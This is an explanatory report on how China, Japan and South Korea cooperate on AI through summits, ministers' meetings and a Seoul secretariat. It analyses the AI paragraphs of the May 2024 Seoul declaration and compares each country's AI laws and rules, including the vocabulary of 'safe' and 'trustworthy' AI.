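# China, Japan and South Korea: Government Cooperation on AI

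## How the three governments cooperate: summits, ministers and a shared secretariat

China, Japan and South Korea have held regular three-way talks since 1999, on matters from dust storms and patents to disaster relief. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a recent and still small part of them. The leaders included it in a list of useful technologies in a 2018 joint declaration, and in May 2024 they agreed to try to restart two ministers' meetings that deal with it. The three governments cooperate through a summit held at irregular intervals, about twenty series of ministers' meetings, several dozen groups of officials and a small secretariat in Seoul. Anything they do together on AI has to go through these channels, which operate by consent at every level. They have no treaty on AI and no joint body that regulates or tests it.

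### The summit

In November 1999 the Chinese premier Zhu Rongji, the Japanese prime minister Keizo Obuchi and the South Korean president Kim Dae-jung had breakfast together in the Philippines. They were there for the ASEAN Plus Three summit, where the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN meets with China, Japan and South Korea. *China-Japan-ROK Cooperation (1999-2012)*, a 2012 white paper from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, dates three-way cooperation from that breakfast. (ROK stands for Republic of Korea, South Korea's official name.) For the next nine years the three countries' leaders met only on the sidelines of ASEAN summits. In December 2008 they held their first separate summit, in Fukuoka, Japan, and decided to hold one every year.

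They kept roughly to that schedule until the fifth summit in 2012. The sixth came in November 2015, the seventh in May 2018, the eighth in December 2019 and the ninth in May 2024. The Vietnamese broadcaster VOV World, in *Top diplomats of China, Japan, S.Korea seek to boost three-way ties*, attributed the interruptions to bilateral disputes and the COVID-19 pandemic.

Japan sends its prime minister to the summits and South Korea sends its president. China has always sent its premier, who heads the government but ranks below the president and party leader, so China's most powerful leader does not take part. The host country chairs the summit, and hosting has rotated from Japan to China to South Korea since the Fukuoka summit.

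The chair prepares the meeting but cannot make the other two governments attend. The summit declarations contain no voting rule and no penalty for staying away. Because a trilateral summit needs all three governments, any of them can stop one by not agreeing to a date. South Korea was due to host after the Chengdu summit of December 2019, but the Seoul summit did not take place until May 2024. In November 2023, the three foreign ministers agreed only to hold it at the earliest convenient time, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Japan is the next host, and a dispute between Tokyo and Beijing has delayed its summit since November 2025.

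### The secretariat

South Korea proposed a permanent office in 2009, and the three governments signed an agreement to create it in December 2010. The office, called the Trilateral Cooperation Secretariat (TCS), opened in Seoul in September 2011. Kim Sung-hwan, then South Korea's foreign minister, called the agreement the first treaty among the three governments, VietnamPlus reported.

The secretariat has little power by design. Its founding treaty, *Agreement on the Establishment of the Trilateral Cooperation Secretariat* (published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs), has it provide "administrative and technical support" for the governments' meetings. It may look for joint projects, but it has to take them to those meetings for adoption. The three foreign ministers supervise it, and the governments share its running costs equally. A secretary-general and two deputies, one person from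 each country, make its decisions by consensus. These provisions do not let the TCS call a ministers' meeting or oblige a ministry to carry out what its minister signed. Its staff did not attend a meeting of the three ICT (information and communications technology) ministers until 2018, or one of the science ministers until 2019.

The post of secretary-general rotates in the order South Korea, Japan, China. In March 2025 the governments lengthened the terms of the secretariat's leaders from two years to three through the *Protocol Amending the Agreement on the Establishment of the Trilateral Cooperation Secretariat* (also from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). Tatsushi Nishioka of Japan took office as secretary-general in September 2026, with Kim Han-kyu of South Korea and Li Jing of China as deputies. They serve until 31 August 2029, according to The Korea Herald's *FM Cho calls for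 stronger S. Korea-China-Japan cooperation for regional peace* (2026).

### How leaders, ministers and officials feed each other

In 2012, China's foreign ministry counted 18 series of ministers' meetings and more than 50 working-level channels below the summit. By the end of 2019, the leaders counted 21 series and more than 70 channels.

The leaders start some joint work at their summits, while ministers start other work and prepare the summits. In May 2010, at a summit on the South Korean island of Jeju, the leaders agreed to cooperate more against terrorism, and officials held a first consultation on it in March 2011. The same summit issued a statement on technical standards, and the three countries' standards agencies signed a memorandum in December 2010 to carry it out. Talks on Latin America began at a lower level. A committee of foreign ministers proposed them in 2004, and directors-general,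 the officials who head ministry departments, began them in 2006. Foreign ministers also met in Tokyo in August 2016 to prepare for a summit, which was held 21 months later.

Ministers can keep meeting when the leaders do not. Between the summits of 2015 and 2018, the three countries held 21 ministerial meetings, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2018). The ministers responsible for health, education, the environment, finance, transport, culture, sport, trade and disaster management all met, but the ICT and science ministers did not. Their last meetings before 2024 came soon after summits. The ICT ministers met 19 days after the leaders in 2018, and the science ministers met two days after them in 2019. Ministries can hardly arrange a meeting in two days, so preparations for the summit and the science meeting must have overlapped. In these two fields, the summit seems to have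 served more to give ministers the political clearance they needed to meet than to give them instructions.

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) and South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) run the ICT channel. MSIT also attends the science meeting, where its counterparts are China's Ministry of Science and Technology and Japan's Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology. AI falls under both channels, so South Korea can discuss it through one ministry, while China and Japan each have to coordinate two. The three foreign ministries handle the summits and the secretariat.

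### What the texts commit a government to

The TCS agreement is a treaty. It took effect only after each government had completed its internal procedures, and they can amend it only by written agreement. The texts that deal with AI are of other kinds:

- A joint declaration or joint statement, from leaders or ministers, is a political promise. No court or panel can enforce it.
- An arrangement or memorandum between ministries sets out how they intend to work together, with subjects, committees and a timetable.
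- Joint minutes record what the participants discussed at a meeting and usually promise least.
- A readout is one government's own account. The other two have not agreed to it, and it may include proposals that they never accepted.

How firm a commitment in a declaration is depends more on the verb than on the subject. "Decide" is the strongest verb in common use. In their 2018 declaration, the leaders decided to conclude a memorandum on liquefied natural gas, but only "on an appropriate occasion", which leaves the date open (JapanGov, *Japan-China-ROK Trilateral Summit Meeting, Japan-ROK Summit Meeting, Japan-China Summit Meeting*, 2018). "Will" can be just as firm when the promised action can be checked. In 2024 the leaders wrote that they would designate 2025–2026 a year of cultural exchange (*Joint Declaration of the Ninth ROK-Japan-China Trilateral Summit*, 2024, "The World and Japan"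 Database). Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the year's opening ceremony in April 2025 (*Japan-China-ROK Trilateral Cooperation*, 2025).

When the leaders say they will "strive to" do something, they commit to making an effort but not to achieving a result. In 2024, for example, they said they would strive to raise travel among the three countries to 40 million trips by 2030, so missing that figure would not break a promise. When they "note" something, they put a fact or an opinion on record without committing to anything, as they did with the 15,000 students who had taken part in a university exchange programme. They used "strive to" in the 2024 passage on restarting the two ministers' meetings and "note" in the one on South Korea's AI diplomacy.

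The words "we decided the following" stand above most of the 2024 declaration, including passages with weaker verbs, so readers have to judge each commitment by the verb in its own sentence. Even a commitment worded as a decision has not reliably led to regular summits, which matter most here. The leaders decided in 2008 to meet every year, reaffirmed the idea in 2015, and in 2024 pledged again to strive for regular summits.

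### The ICT ministers' meeting, 2002–2018

The ministerial meeting most closely related to AI began as a response to the internet. In December 2001, Japan's telecommunications minister, Toranosuke Katayama, said the three countries would set up regular talks on information technology (The Japan Times, *Japan, South Korea and China eye launch of IT talks*, 2001). In September 2002, he met his counterparts Wu Jichuan of China and Lee Sang-chul of South Korea in Marrakesh, Morocco. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, they adopted a joint declaration and agreed to cooperate on research and development.

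The ministers' channel was busiest in its first years. The ministers adopted a formal arrangement in 2003, amended it in Sapporo in July 2004 and met again in Xiamen in March 2006, where they discussed open-source software, network security and standards for fourth-generation (4G) mobile phones. Below them, officials ran five working groups or forums. In January 2007, the group on mobile communications agreed to coordinate the three countries' policies before that year's World Radiocommunication Conference, where governments would allocate frequencies for 4G. The Trilateral Cooperation Secretariat's *Trilateral Information and Communications Technology Ministers' Meeting*, which covers every level of the channel, lists no sessions of the five groups or forums after 2007.

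At their fifth meeting, in Kuala Lumpur in January 2011, the ministers tried to repair this by signing a revised arrangement. Under its new provisions, a committee of directors-general would prepare the meetings, coordinate joint activities and choose new subjects. The ministers would also meet once a year "in principle", but the next meeting took place more than seven years later.

The lapse in summits does not fully explain that gap, since ministers in other fields kept meeting during the lapse. Some contact on technology also continued. National bodies that promote open-source software held a joint forum, which did not need ministers, every year from 2015 to 2019. They met in each of the three countries in turn and worked on cloud computing and software standards.

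Three full ministers, Seiko Noda of Japan, Miao Wei of China and You Young-min of South Korea, revived the ministers' meeting in Tokyo on 28 May 2018. They exchanged accounts of their policies and signed joint minutes, according to *Results of Sixth Meeting of Japanese, Chinese, and Korean Information and Communications Cabinet Ministers* (2018), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. They also acknowledged that the 2011 arrangement needed revising and that officials should consult regularly on the revision. The seventh meeting did not take place until April 2025, in Suzhou.

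### The science and technology ministers' meeting, 2007–2019

The science ministers first met in Seoul in January 2007. The Trilateral Cooperation Secretariat's page *Science and Technology* gives two dates for that meeting, 11 and 12 January. The ministers met again in Tokyo on 24 May 2009, in Shanghai on 28 April 2012 and in Seoul on 26 December 2019. In 2012, China's foreign ministry described the meetings as biennial. In Shanghai, the ministers scheduled the next one for 2014 in South Korea, but it took place five years late.

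Unlike the ICT meeting, this channel produced shared funding for research. In Tokyo in 2009 the ministers launched a joint programme funded by one agency in each country. By early 2012 it had supported six projects in two rounds, on subjects such as sewage treatment, new materials, disaster prevention and energy saving, and the agencies opened a third round that April. Then the programme lapsed too. The ministers agreed to resume it when they met in Seoul in 2019, according to the Trilateral Cooperation Secretariat's *4th Trilateral Ministerial Meeting on Science and Technology, Seoul ROK* (2019). They also declared 2020 a year of three-way cooperation in science and innovation, as CGTN reported in *China, Japan, ROK agree to resume joint research program* (2019). The pandemic began within weeks, and the ministers had not met again by the time the leaders gathered in Seoul in 2024.

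### AI on the agenda before 2024

The 2018 declaration lists AI last in a group of technologies, after brain science, the Internet of Things (everyday objects connected to a network) and big data. The leaders said they would "strive to make maximum use" of these technologies for economic growth, social welfare and solving global problems. The sentence presents AI only as a tool and does not mention its risks. The leaders also gave the ICT ministers' meeting the task of promoting joint research, technology cooperation and staff exchanges. After the ministers met in Tokyo that month, companies from the three countries presented their work on AI, 5G, connected devices and very high-resolution television, according to the Trilateral Cooperation Secretariat's *6th Trilateral ICT Ministerial Meeting was held in Tokyo, Japan* (2018).

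The Chengdu summit followed a year and a half later. Its main text, the *Trilateral Cooperation Vision for the Next Decade* (2019), published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, does not mention AI. One of its eight headings is about leading "the scientific and technological revolution", but under it the leaders promised only to advance science cooperation through existing channels and to encourage cooperation on the digital economy and telecommunications. The one clear piece of joint AI work from these years came from the three countries' research councils, which fund university science. Their joint programme, A3 Foresight, had two topics for 2020, one of which was AI-based technology for connected devices.

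The foreign ministers met in Busan in November 2023, for the first time in over four years, to prepare for the summit's return. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's readout, *Wang Yi Attends the Tenth China-Japan-ROK Trilateral Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2023), Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for closer cooperation in big data, blockchain and AI, along with stable supply chains. According to the readout, the other two ministers spoke more generally of science, technology and digital transformation. South Korea's account of the meeting does not mention AI, but lists "science and technology and digital transition" as one of six fields in which the ministers agreed to pursue projects. Six months before the Seoul summit, then, China had proposed cooperation on AI as part of industrial cooperation, but the three governments had agreed only to work together in the broader field.

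## The Seoul summit declaration of May 2024

The summit resumed in Seoul on 27 May 2024, six months after the foreign ministers met in Busan. South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol hosted Japanese Prime Minister Fumio Kishida and Chinese Premier Li Qiang. They issued a joint declaration of 38 numbered paragraphs and two joint statements, on intellectual property and on pandemics. The declaration deals with AI in paragraphs 31 and 32, which total three sentences.

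### Why the summit returned

The pandemic, which began soon after the Chengdu summit of December 2019, explains only part of the gap of more than four years before the next summit. Relations between Japan and South Korea had already reached a postwar low around 2018, according to the Nippon.com article *Security Tensions Overshadow First Japan-China-Korea Summit since 2019*. The two governments were in dispute over Koreans whom Japan had forced to work during the Second World War, and over the "comfort women" in its military brothels. Pacheco Pardo (2024), who writes on South Korea's foreign policy, puts more weight on China's tensions with both neighbours.

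Yoon took office in May 2022 and repaired relations with Tokyo. In August 2023 he and Kishida met the US president at Camp David and agreed to coordinate their two alliances with the United States more closely. Three months later, China's foreign minister agreed in Busan to revive the summit. Godard and Defer (2024), in *Weighing the Pertinence of Dialogue and Diplomacy in Northeast Asia*, connect the two events, suggesting that China came back to offset American influence over its neighbours. Oskar Pietrewicz gives a similar explanation in PISM's *China, Japan, and South Korea Resume Trilateral Dialogue* (2024). The timing is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Pacheco Pardo reports that South Korean officials said in private that Beijing was as keen on the summit as Seoul, whereas in the past Seoul had arguably been keener. Those officials had an interest in making their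 own position look strong.

Japan and South Korea had their own reasons. China is the largest trading partner of both. Godard and Defer also point to the US presidential election due that November, which made future US commitments in Asia uncertain.

### What each leader wanted

Yoon's main requests concerned trade and North Korea. He called for a prompt return to three-way free trade talks, which had stopped in 2019, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea-Japan-China Business Summit Held*. North Korea had announced a satellite launch for the day of the summit, and at the leaders' press conference Yoon demanded a firm international response. The newspaper's report of his remarks there, *President Yoon*, also covers travel, supply chains, air pollution and crime. It does not mention AI, although South Korea had hosted the AI Seoul Summit days earlier.

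Before leaving Tokyo, Kishida told reporters he hoped the meeting would revive the three-way process (Cabinet Public Affairs Office, *Press Conference by Prime Minister Kishida*, 2024). At the summit he presented Japan's ideas on people-to-people exchanges, a sustainable society and cooperation with ASEAN (Government of Japan, 2024). He raised AI separately that afternoon, at a business meeting attended by about 240 people, as one of the new fields in which the three countries could help companies find opportunities.

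Li asked for more on technology than the other two leaders. The third of his five proposals was for joint innovation and cooperation in "frontier areas", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's readout, *Li Qiang stressed at the ninth China-Japan-ROK trilateral summit meeting* (2024). The readout does not mention AI, but Li did afterwards, when the leaders addressed the press together. Cao (2024), in *Li urges more three-nation cooperation*, paraphrases him as calling for closer work in frontier areas such as AI, the digital economy and the green economy. Wang Yi had proposed something similar in Busan, and he too treated AI as a branch of industry and did not mention its risks. Li also announced that China would set up a "China-Japan-ROK Innovation Cooperation Center" on its territory. The joint declaration does not mention the centre, so it remained a Chinese offer rather than a three-way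 project.

AI was a minor topic at the summit. The agenda in the Trilateral Cooperation Secretariat's *Mechanism Search* has two substantive items: the direction of three-way cooperation and regional peace. Japan's account, China's readout and the Secretariat's summary all omit AI.

### Paragraph 31: two meetings

Paragraph 31 is a single sentence that begins with the leaders "recognizing" the growing importance of cooperation in science and technology, including AI. This opening gives a reason for what follows but commits them to nothing. Still, AI is the only technology named in it, whereas in 2018 the leaders put AI last in a list of four.

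In the other half of the sentence, the leaders promised to "strive to resume" the science and technology ministers' meeting and the ICT ministers' meeting. They set no date, chose no host and did not ask the ministers to discuss AI, which appears only in the reason for meeting. Meetings on other subjects, such as research grants and mobile networks, would therefore have fulfilled the promise.

### Paragraph 32: what the leaders "note"

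In paragraph 32 the leaders first note a need to deal "promptly" with the "possible impacts" of AI on people's everyday lives. They do not say whether each government, the three together or the United Nations should do this. "Impacts" covers benefits as well as harms, and "promptly", though the most urgent word in the AI passage, sets no deadline. The sentence still goes beyond the 2018 declaration, which treated AI purely as a tool, because the leaders now accept that AI may have effects to which governments have to respond.

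In the same sentence, the leaders note "the importance of mutual communication on AI". Communication is less than cooperation, and they named no channel for it. They were slightly more definite about export controls, which are government limits on selling sensitive technology abroad. In paragraph 25 they agreed on the need "to continue communication" on these, which implies that some was already taking place. Export controls help decide which advanced chips a country can buy, so they affect AI development more directly than anything in paragraphs 31 and 32. The declaration does not link export controls to AI and, as Godard and Defer point out, does not mention China's complaint that its neighbours were joining US-led limits on semiconductor technology.

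In the declaration's last sentence on AI, the leaders note that the South Korean government contributed to "establishing global governance" by hosting the AI Seoul Summit. They describe the aim of that governance as "safe, secure, trustworthy, innovative, inclusive, and responsible AI". These six adjectives do not set a shared standard, though a quick reader could mistake them for one. The three governments do not undertake to make their own AI systems safe or trustworthy, to test them, or to judge them by common criteria. They also do not define any of the six words or refer to a document that does.

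Three of the adjectives match the themes of the AI Seoul Summit. Ministers there had called for safety, innovation and inclusivity, according to the Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (2024). The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders' text on safety research, lists Japan and South Korea, but not China, among the governments behind it. By noting only that South Korea had hosted the summit, Li could acknowledge it without endorsing what others had signed there.

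"Note" is a cool word for a summit that one of the signatories hosted. Elsewhere in the declaration, as published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the leaders "appreciate" the work of Laos as ASEAN's chair and "welcome" a communiqué from their environment ministers. The choice of "note" looks deliberate, because the drafters could have praised the AI summit without having South Korea praise itself, as they did in paragraph 4, where only Japan and China express appreciation for South Korea's work as chair of the three-way process. The text cannot show which government insisted on "note".

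In paragraph 33, the leaders recognise the importance of academic exchanges and of joint research and development. Their example is a "green and low-carbon society", and the paragraph does not mention AI.

### The AI text beside the other pledges

The declaration covers six areas of cooperation, and the leaders were more specific in several of them than they were on AI.

| Subject | What the leaders undertook | Number or date | Who is to act |
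| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Travel among the three countries | "strive to increase" it | 40 million by 2030 | No body named |
| CAMPUS Asia, a university exchange programme | "actively support" it | 30,000 students by the end of 2030 | The existing programme |
| Pandemics | A separate joint statement with five numbered points | None | Governments and national public health institutes |
| Intellectual property | A separate joint statement with instructions | "over the next decade" | The three patent offices |
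| Disaster management and counter-terrorism meetings | Make the region safer by resuming them | "in due course" | The two existing channels |
| Free trade agreement | "keep discussions for speeding up negotiations" | None | No body named |
| AI | "strive to resume" two ministers' meetings; "note" the rest | None | Science and ICT ministers, for the meetings only |

The travel target uses the same noncommittal verb as the promise on ministers' meetings, but it includes a number and a year, so progress can be measured and officials can cite it as a goal. In 2025, shortly before the year of cultural exchange opened, Wang Yi urged the three countries to reach the 40 million target, China Daily reported. The AI paragraphs give ministers no such goal to cite. They also come with no funding, whereas the leaders planned to draw on an existing ASEAN Plus Three fund for start-ups.

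The *Joint Statement on Future Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness and Response* (2024) is not especially strict. It has no budget, and the leaders often only "endeavor" or "seek" to act. But it is a separate document that opens with the words "decided as follows" and covers joint research, access to vaccines and closer work among the three public health institutes. This gave the health ministers something to take up at their next meeting, in Tokyo. They acknowledged the leaders' text in their joint statement, published by Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, and the Secretariat's head urged them to build on it.

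The summit's firmest wording on AI is in the *Joint Statement on a 10 Year Vision for Trilateral IP Cooperation* (2024), rather than in paragraph 31 or 32. In it, the leaders "instructed" the three patent offices to improve their rules and examination practices for inventions in fields such as AI and the Internet of Things, so that inventors get a suitable type of right in good time. The statement gives named agencies a task and a period of ten years. This could matter in practice, since the three offices handle over 60 per cent of the world's patent applications. Tom Ramage, in the Korea Economic Institute's *The Shared Economic Interests at the Center of Korea-Japan-China Trilateralism* (2024), treats the statement as the summit's main result on technology. However, the statement's purpose is to protect the owners of inventions, and it does not deal with the safety of AI systems or their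 effects on the public.

Much of the difference probably comes from how recently each group had met before the summit. The heads of the patent offices had held their 23rd meeting in November 2023, and the health ministers their 16th that December, so both groups had recent work to present to the leaders. The ICT ministers had not met since 2018, nor the science ministers since 2019, so no three-way group of ministers had prepared anything on AI. This does not explain every case, because the meetings on disaster management and counter-terrorism had also lapsed, yet the leaders still used "will" for them, qualified by "in due course".

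In paragraph 12, the leaders say they "will strengthen" cooperation through ministers' meetings in fields "including" education, culture, tourism, sports, trade, public health and agriculture. This firmer wording does not expressly cover science and ICT, the two channels on which AI cooperation depends. The omission is weak evidence about the leaders' priorities, because "including" leaves the list open and the list also omits the environment, whose ministers had met 24 times.

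The three governments at least agreed on common wording about AI, but they did worse on other subjects. On North Korea the leaders "reiterated positions" "respectively", which means that each government kept its own. In the Korea Economic Institute's *2024 Korea-Japan-China Trilateral Summit* (2024), Terrence Matsuo contrasts this with the Chengdu summit, where the leaders had committed to complete denuclearisation.

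### Whether the vagueness was worth it

Analysts judged the summit mostly on trade and security, so their verdicts apply only indirectly to the AI paragraphs. Several thought the meeting itself was the achievement. Howell (2024) took this view in *Landmark summit brings little progress on regional security in northeast Asia*, while finding little movement on security. Moon Chung-in, a former adviser to the South Korean president Moon Jae-in, called the summit a "modest, but valuable restart" in Global Times' *Seoul summit offers valuable momentum for China-Japan-S.Korea cooperation* (2024). Godard and Defer argue that the leaders meant to set a baseline for future meetings, and that they won some easy successes by keeping to less political subjects. Andrew Yeo of the Brookings Institution, a US research institute, said in SCMP's *China-Japan-South Korea summit fails to cover key security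 issues* that the summit has traditionally dealt with soft topics, so nobody had expected much on the hard ones.

On this view, the three governments could agree on an AI text only because its wording was vague. A common standard would have required them to agree on what "safe" means, and perhaps on the standing of summit texts that China had not joined. A passage on chips would have raised the issue of American export controls. The leaders could all accept a promise to try to restart two meetings, and that promise made it politically safer for their ministries to begin arranging them. The ICT ministers met eleven months later.

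Pacheco Pardo found the declaration longer and more detailed than expected but "limited in substance and new initiatives", and doubted that much would follow. Some observers in Japan said that the summit had produced no results. *The Significance of East Asia's Trilateral Summit* (2024), published in The Diplomat, rejects that criticism, pointing to the trade talks and the shared concern about ageing populations, but does not mention AI. The criticism fits the AI paragraphs better than most of the declaration, because they did not commit the two groups of ministers to meet again.

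The critics are right that the text commits the three governments to little. The defenders have a good case on the ministers' meetings, where a weak promise was enough to reopen a channel. Their case is weaker for paragraph 32, because a weak promise is a compromise only if somebody wanted more and gave it up. In their reported remarks, Li asked for cooperation on technology and Kishida spoke of business opportunities, while Yoon kept to other subjects. None of them is on record at the summit as asking for common rules on AI. The leaders may have promised little on AI safety because they were not seeking much from one another.

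## What safe and trustworthy AI means in each country's rules

When the three leaders wrote of "safe, secure, trustworthy" AI in May 2024, only China had binding rules specifically for AI services. South Korea and Japan have since passed AI laws. South Korea's law places a few duties on companies and sets small fines, while Japan's relies almost entirely on voluntary cooperation. China still has no general AI law, but its internet regulator can keep a chatbot from the public until the company shows that the chatbot's answers are acceptable.

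### South Korea: a few duties and small fines

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act (AI기본법) in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it is industrial policy. Only six of the 46 articles in the amended text from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) set out what AI companies must do, while many of the others concern support for research, start-ups and data centres. Amendments in force since July 2026 direct public bodies to consider AI products first and provide support for people who are vulnerable in their use of AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

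The duties apply to "AI business operators", which either develop AI or use another company's AI to provide a product or service. People who merely use the product have no duties. That includes broadcasters and publishers who work with AI tools, as Cho (2026) explains in *Could you be fined for AI content?*

The Act's main category is "high-impact AI" (고영향 인공지능). *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines it as systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and that operate in one of ten areas: energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric data in criminal investigations, decisions such as hiring and lending, transport, public services and pupil assessment. The government can add more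 areas by decree.

A company judges for itself whether its system qualifies, and can ask the ministry to confirm. If the system qualifies, the company has to manage risks, explain the system's results as far as is technically feasible, protect users, assign people to oversee the system and keep records. It should also "endeavor" to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights, but faces no penalty if it doesn't.

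Almost no services fall into this category in practice, although it is broad on paper. The ministry narrowed it through guidelines, so that hiring software, for instance, counts only if it is fully automated, according to Park (2026) in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*. In January 2026 the government believed that no service in the country qualified, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. By September companies had sent in only about ten requests for confirmation. The ministry is rewriting the guidelines and hopes to finish in January 2027, according to the newspaper Seoul Shinmun in *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다”* (2026).

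It is also unclear whom the duties protect. Park gives the example of an employer that uses a developer's software to screen job applicants. Under the European Union's AI Act, the developer and the employer both have duties that protect the applicant. Under the Korean ministry's reading, the employer is the "user", so the developer has to protect the employer. The guidelines also recommend considering the people affected, but Park finds no basis for that in the Act. Park sits on the presidential AI council and has helped draft amendments, so he is not a neutral observer. Still, the Act's provisions on advance notice and on deepfakes refer to users, as he says.

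A separate duty covers the most powerful systems. It applies if training took at least 10²⁶ calculations, the system uses state-of-the-art technology and its risks could have broad and serious effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. The company must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the minister. In January the government believed that no model in the world met all three conditions. Park cites estimates that training two American models, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, took several times the threshold number of calculations. Both can be right, because that threshold is only one of the conditions. Whether the duty ever applies therefore depends heavily on how the ministry judges risk.

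Labelling rules apply to far more companies. A provider of generative AI must tell users beforehand that they are dealing with AI, and must mark the output. A logo on the screen is enough while the output stays inside the service. If a file leaves the service, the provider can use a visible mark or a hidden, machine-readable one, but Park notes that a hidden mark must come with at least one notice that people can see or hear. Realistic fake images, sound and video always need a mark that people can recognise.

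The largest fine is 30 million won, about 20,000 dollars. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, the ministry can fine a company directly for not giving users advance notice or not appointing a required local representative, but it first orders the company to correct a labelling breach. The Korea Herald reported, less precisely, that the ministry can fine a company only if it ignores an order to correct a breach.

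For now, the ministry is hardly using these powers. It announced a grace period of at least one year, during which it investigates only exceptional cases such as deaths or human rights violations. Companies had sent the ministry's help desk 461 online enquiries by late September 2026, 212 of them about the transparency duties, according to Jo (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*.

### Japan: cooperation without penalties

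Japan's parliament approved the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and most of it took effect a week later, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act*. The government's bilingual edition, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025), has chapters on principles, basic measures, a national plan and a headquarters that the prime minister chairs, but none on penalties.

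Companies have one firm duty under the Act. Article 7 says a business using AI "must cooperate" with national and local government measures, while universities and citizens only have to "endeavor" to cooperate. But the Act attaches no consequence to a company's refusal. If AI harms people's rights, the government analyses the case under Article 16 and then gives guidance, advice or information. Under Article 25, the headquarters can also ask companies for help with its work, but it cannot compel them.

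More detailed expectations come from documents issued under and alongside the Act, none of which provides for fines. Article 13 requires the government to draw up guidelines in line with international norms, which it adopted in December 2025. That month the cabinet approved the first national AI plan, which has "trustworthy AI" (信頼できるAI) in its title. Most companies work from an older text, the AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries first published in April 2024. Its recommendations to companies include ensuring safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency.

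Japan has no regulator that can stop or fine an AI service for breaking AI rules, but companies using AI there are still subject to laws on privacy, copyright, product liability and crime. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* adds that, judging by the debates in parliament, the Act should cover foreign companies too.

### China: approval before launch

China regulates AI by type of service. Park lists four main sets of rules, covering recommendation algorithms (in force since March 2022), "deep synthesis", or realistic artificial content (January 2023), generative AI (August 2023) and labels (September 2025). A group of scholars drafted a general AI law in 2024, but Park thinks it is unlikely to be adopted. The nearest equivalent to a general law is an article in the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026. It commits the state to supporting AI research and computing power, improving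 ethical rules and strengthening supervision of risks, but it places no specific new duty on chatbot companies.

China's main rules for chatbots are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法). They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt systems that an organisation uses only internally. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and bars them from generating content that incites people to overthrow the state, promotes separatism or undermines social stability. It also covers discrimination, intellectual property, privacy and health. Article 9 makes the provider responsible for the content as its producer, even when a user wrote the prompt.

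Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, officials treat public chatbots as such services. The filing works much like a licence, though the Chinese word for it, 备案, suggests simple registration. Offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, review the material and test the model before the service opens.

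The tests follow a technical document that a national standards committee, TC260, issued in February 2024 and later turned into a national standard. It lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern core socialist values and nine concern discrimination, while the rest cover commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and accuracy and reliability in sensitive uses. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and when testers draw 1,000 of them, at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. The second set includes questions on China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by having its chatbot refuse all political questions.

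TC260 is also responsible for the *AI Safety Governance Framework* (人工智能安全治理框架), first published in September 2024 and revised a year later. The framework covers more dangers than the binding rules do, including cyberattacks, help with making weapons, and AI that escapes human control. It is guidance, so companies cannot be fined under it.

### The key words in the original languages

Chinese 安全 (*anquan*), Japanese 安全 (*anzen*) and Korean 안전 (*anjeon*), all meaning "safe", are historically the same word, but the Chinese word covers both safety and security, so English translators have to choose. The TC260 framework has "Safety" in its official English title, but The News International's *South Korea passes world’s first comprehensive AI law, reshaping global regulation* calls it the "AI Security Governance Framework" and mistakenly counts it as a law. A Chinese official who promises *anquan*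 AI can mean a model that does not injure anyone, a network that resists hackers, or content that does not threaten the state.

Japanese and Korean usually use a longer word for national security (安全保障, 안전보장), so the plain word for safety (安全, 안전) is closer in meaning to protection from accidents and injury. Japan's business guidelines define safety in roughly that sense, as AI not harming people's lives, bodies or property. Under the guidelines, companies should also take care not to harm minds or the environment. In its chapters on principles and measures, Japan's AI Promotion Act uses 安全 only within the term for national security, when it describes AI as an important technology for national security. For safeguards, the Act uses 適正 (*tekisei*), "appropriate" or "proper", which covers much more than safety and is harder to test.

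English translations differ on the Korean term for trustworthiness. The Korean Act's full title contains 신뢰 (*sinroe*), which CSET translates as "trust" and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* as "reliability". An engineer can measure reliability by checking how often a system gives the right result, but trust also depends on what the public thinks of the company and the government behind it. Chinese texts have separate words, 可靠 (*kekao*) for reliable and 可信 (*kexin*) for trustworthy.

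The Chinese term "controllable", 可控 (*kekong*), has no equivalent in the leaders' 2024 list of adjectives. China's State Council used it in its 2017 AI plan, which called for "safe, reliable and controllable" development. One meaning is human control over the machine. In its 2021 ethical norms, a Chinese government committee explained that people should be able to stop interacting with an AI system, or shut it down, at any time. South Korea's requirement of human oversight for high-impact AI has a similar purpose.

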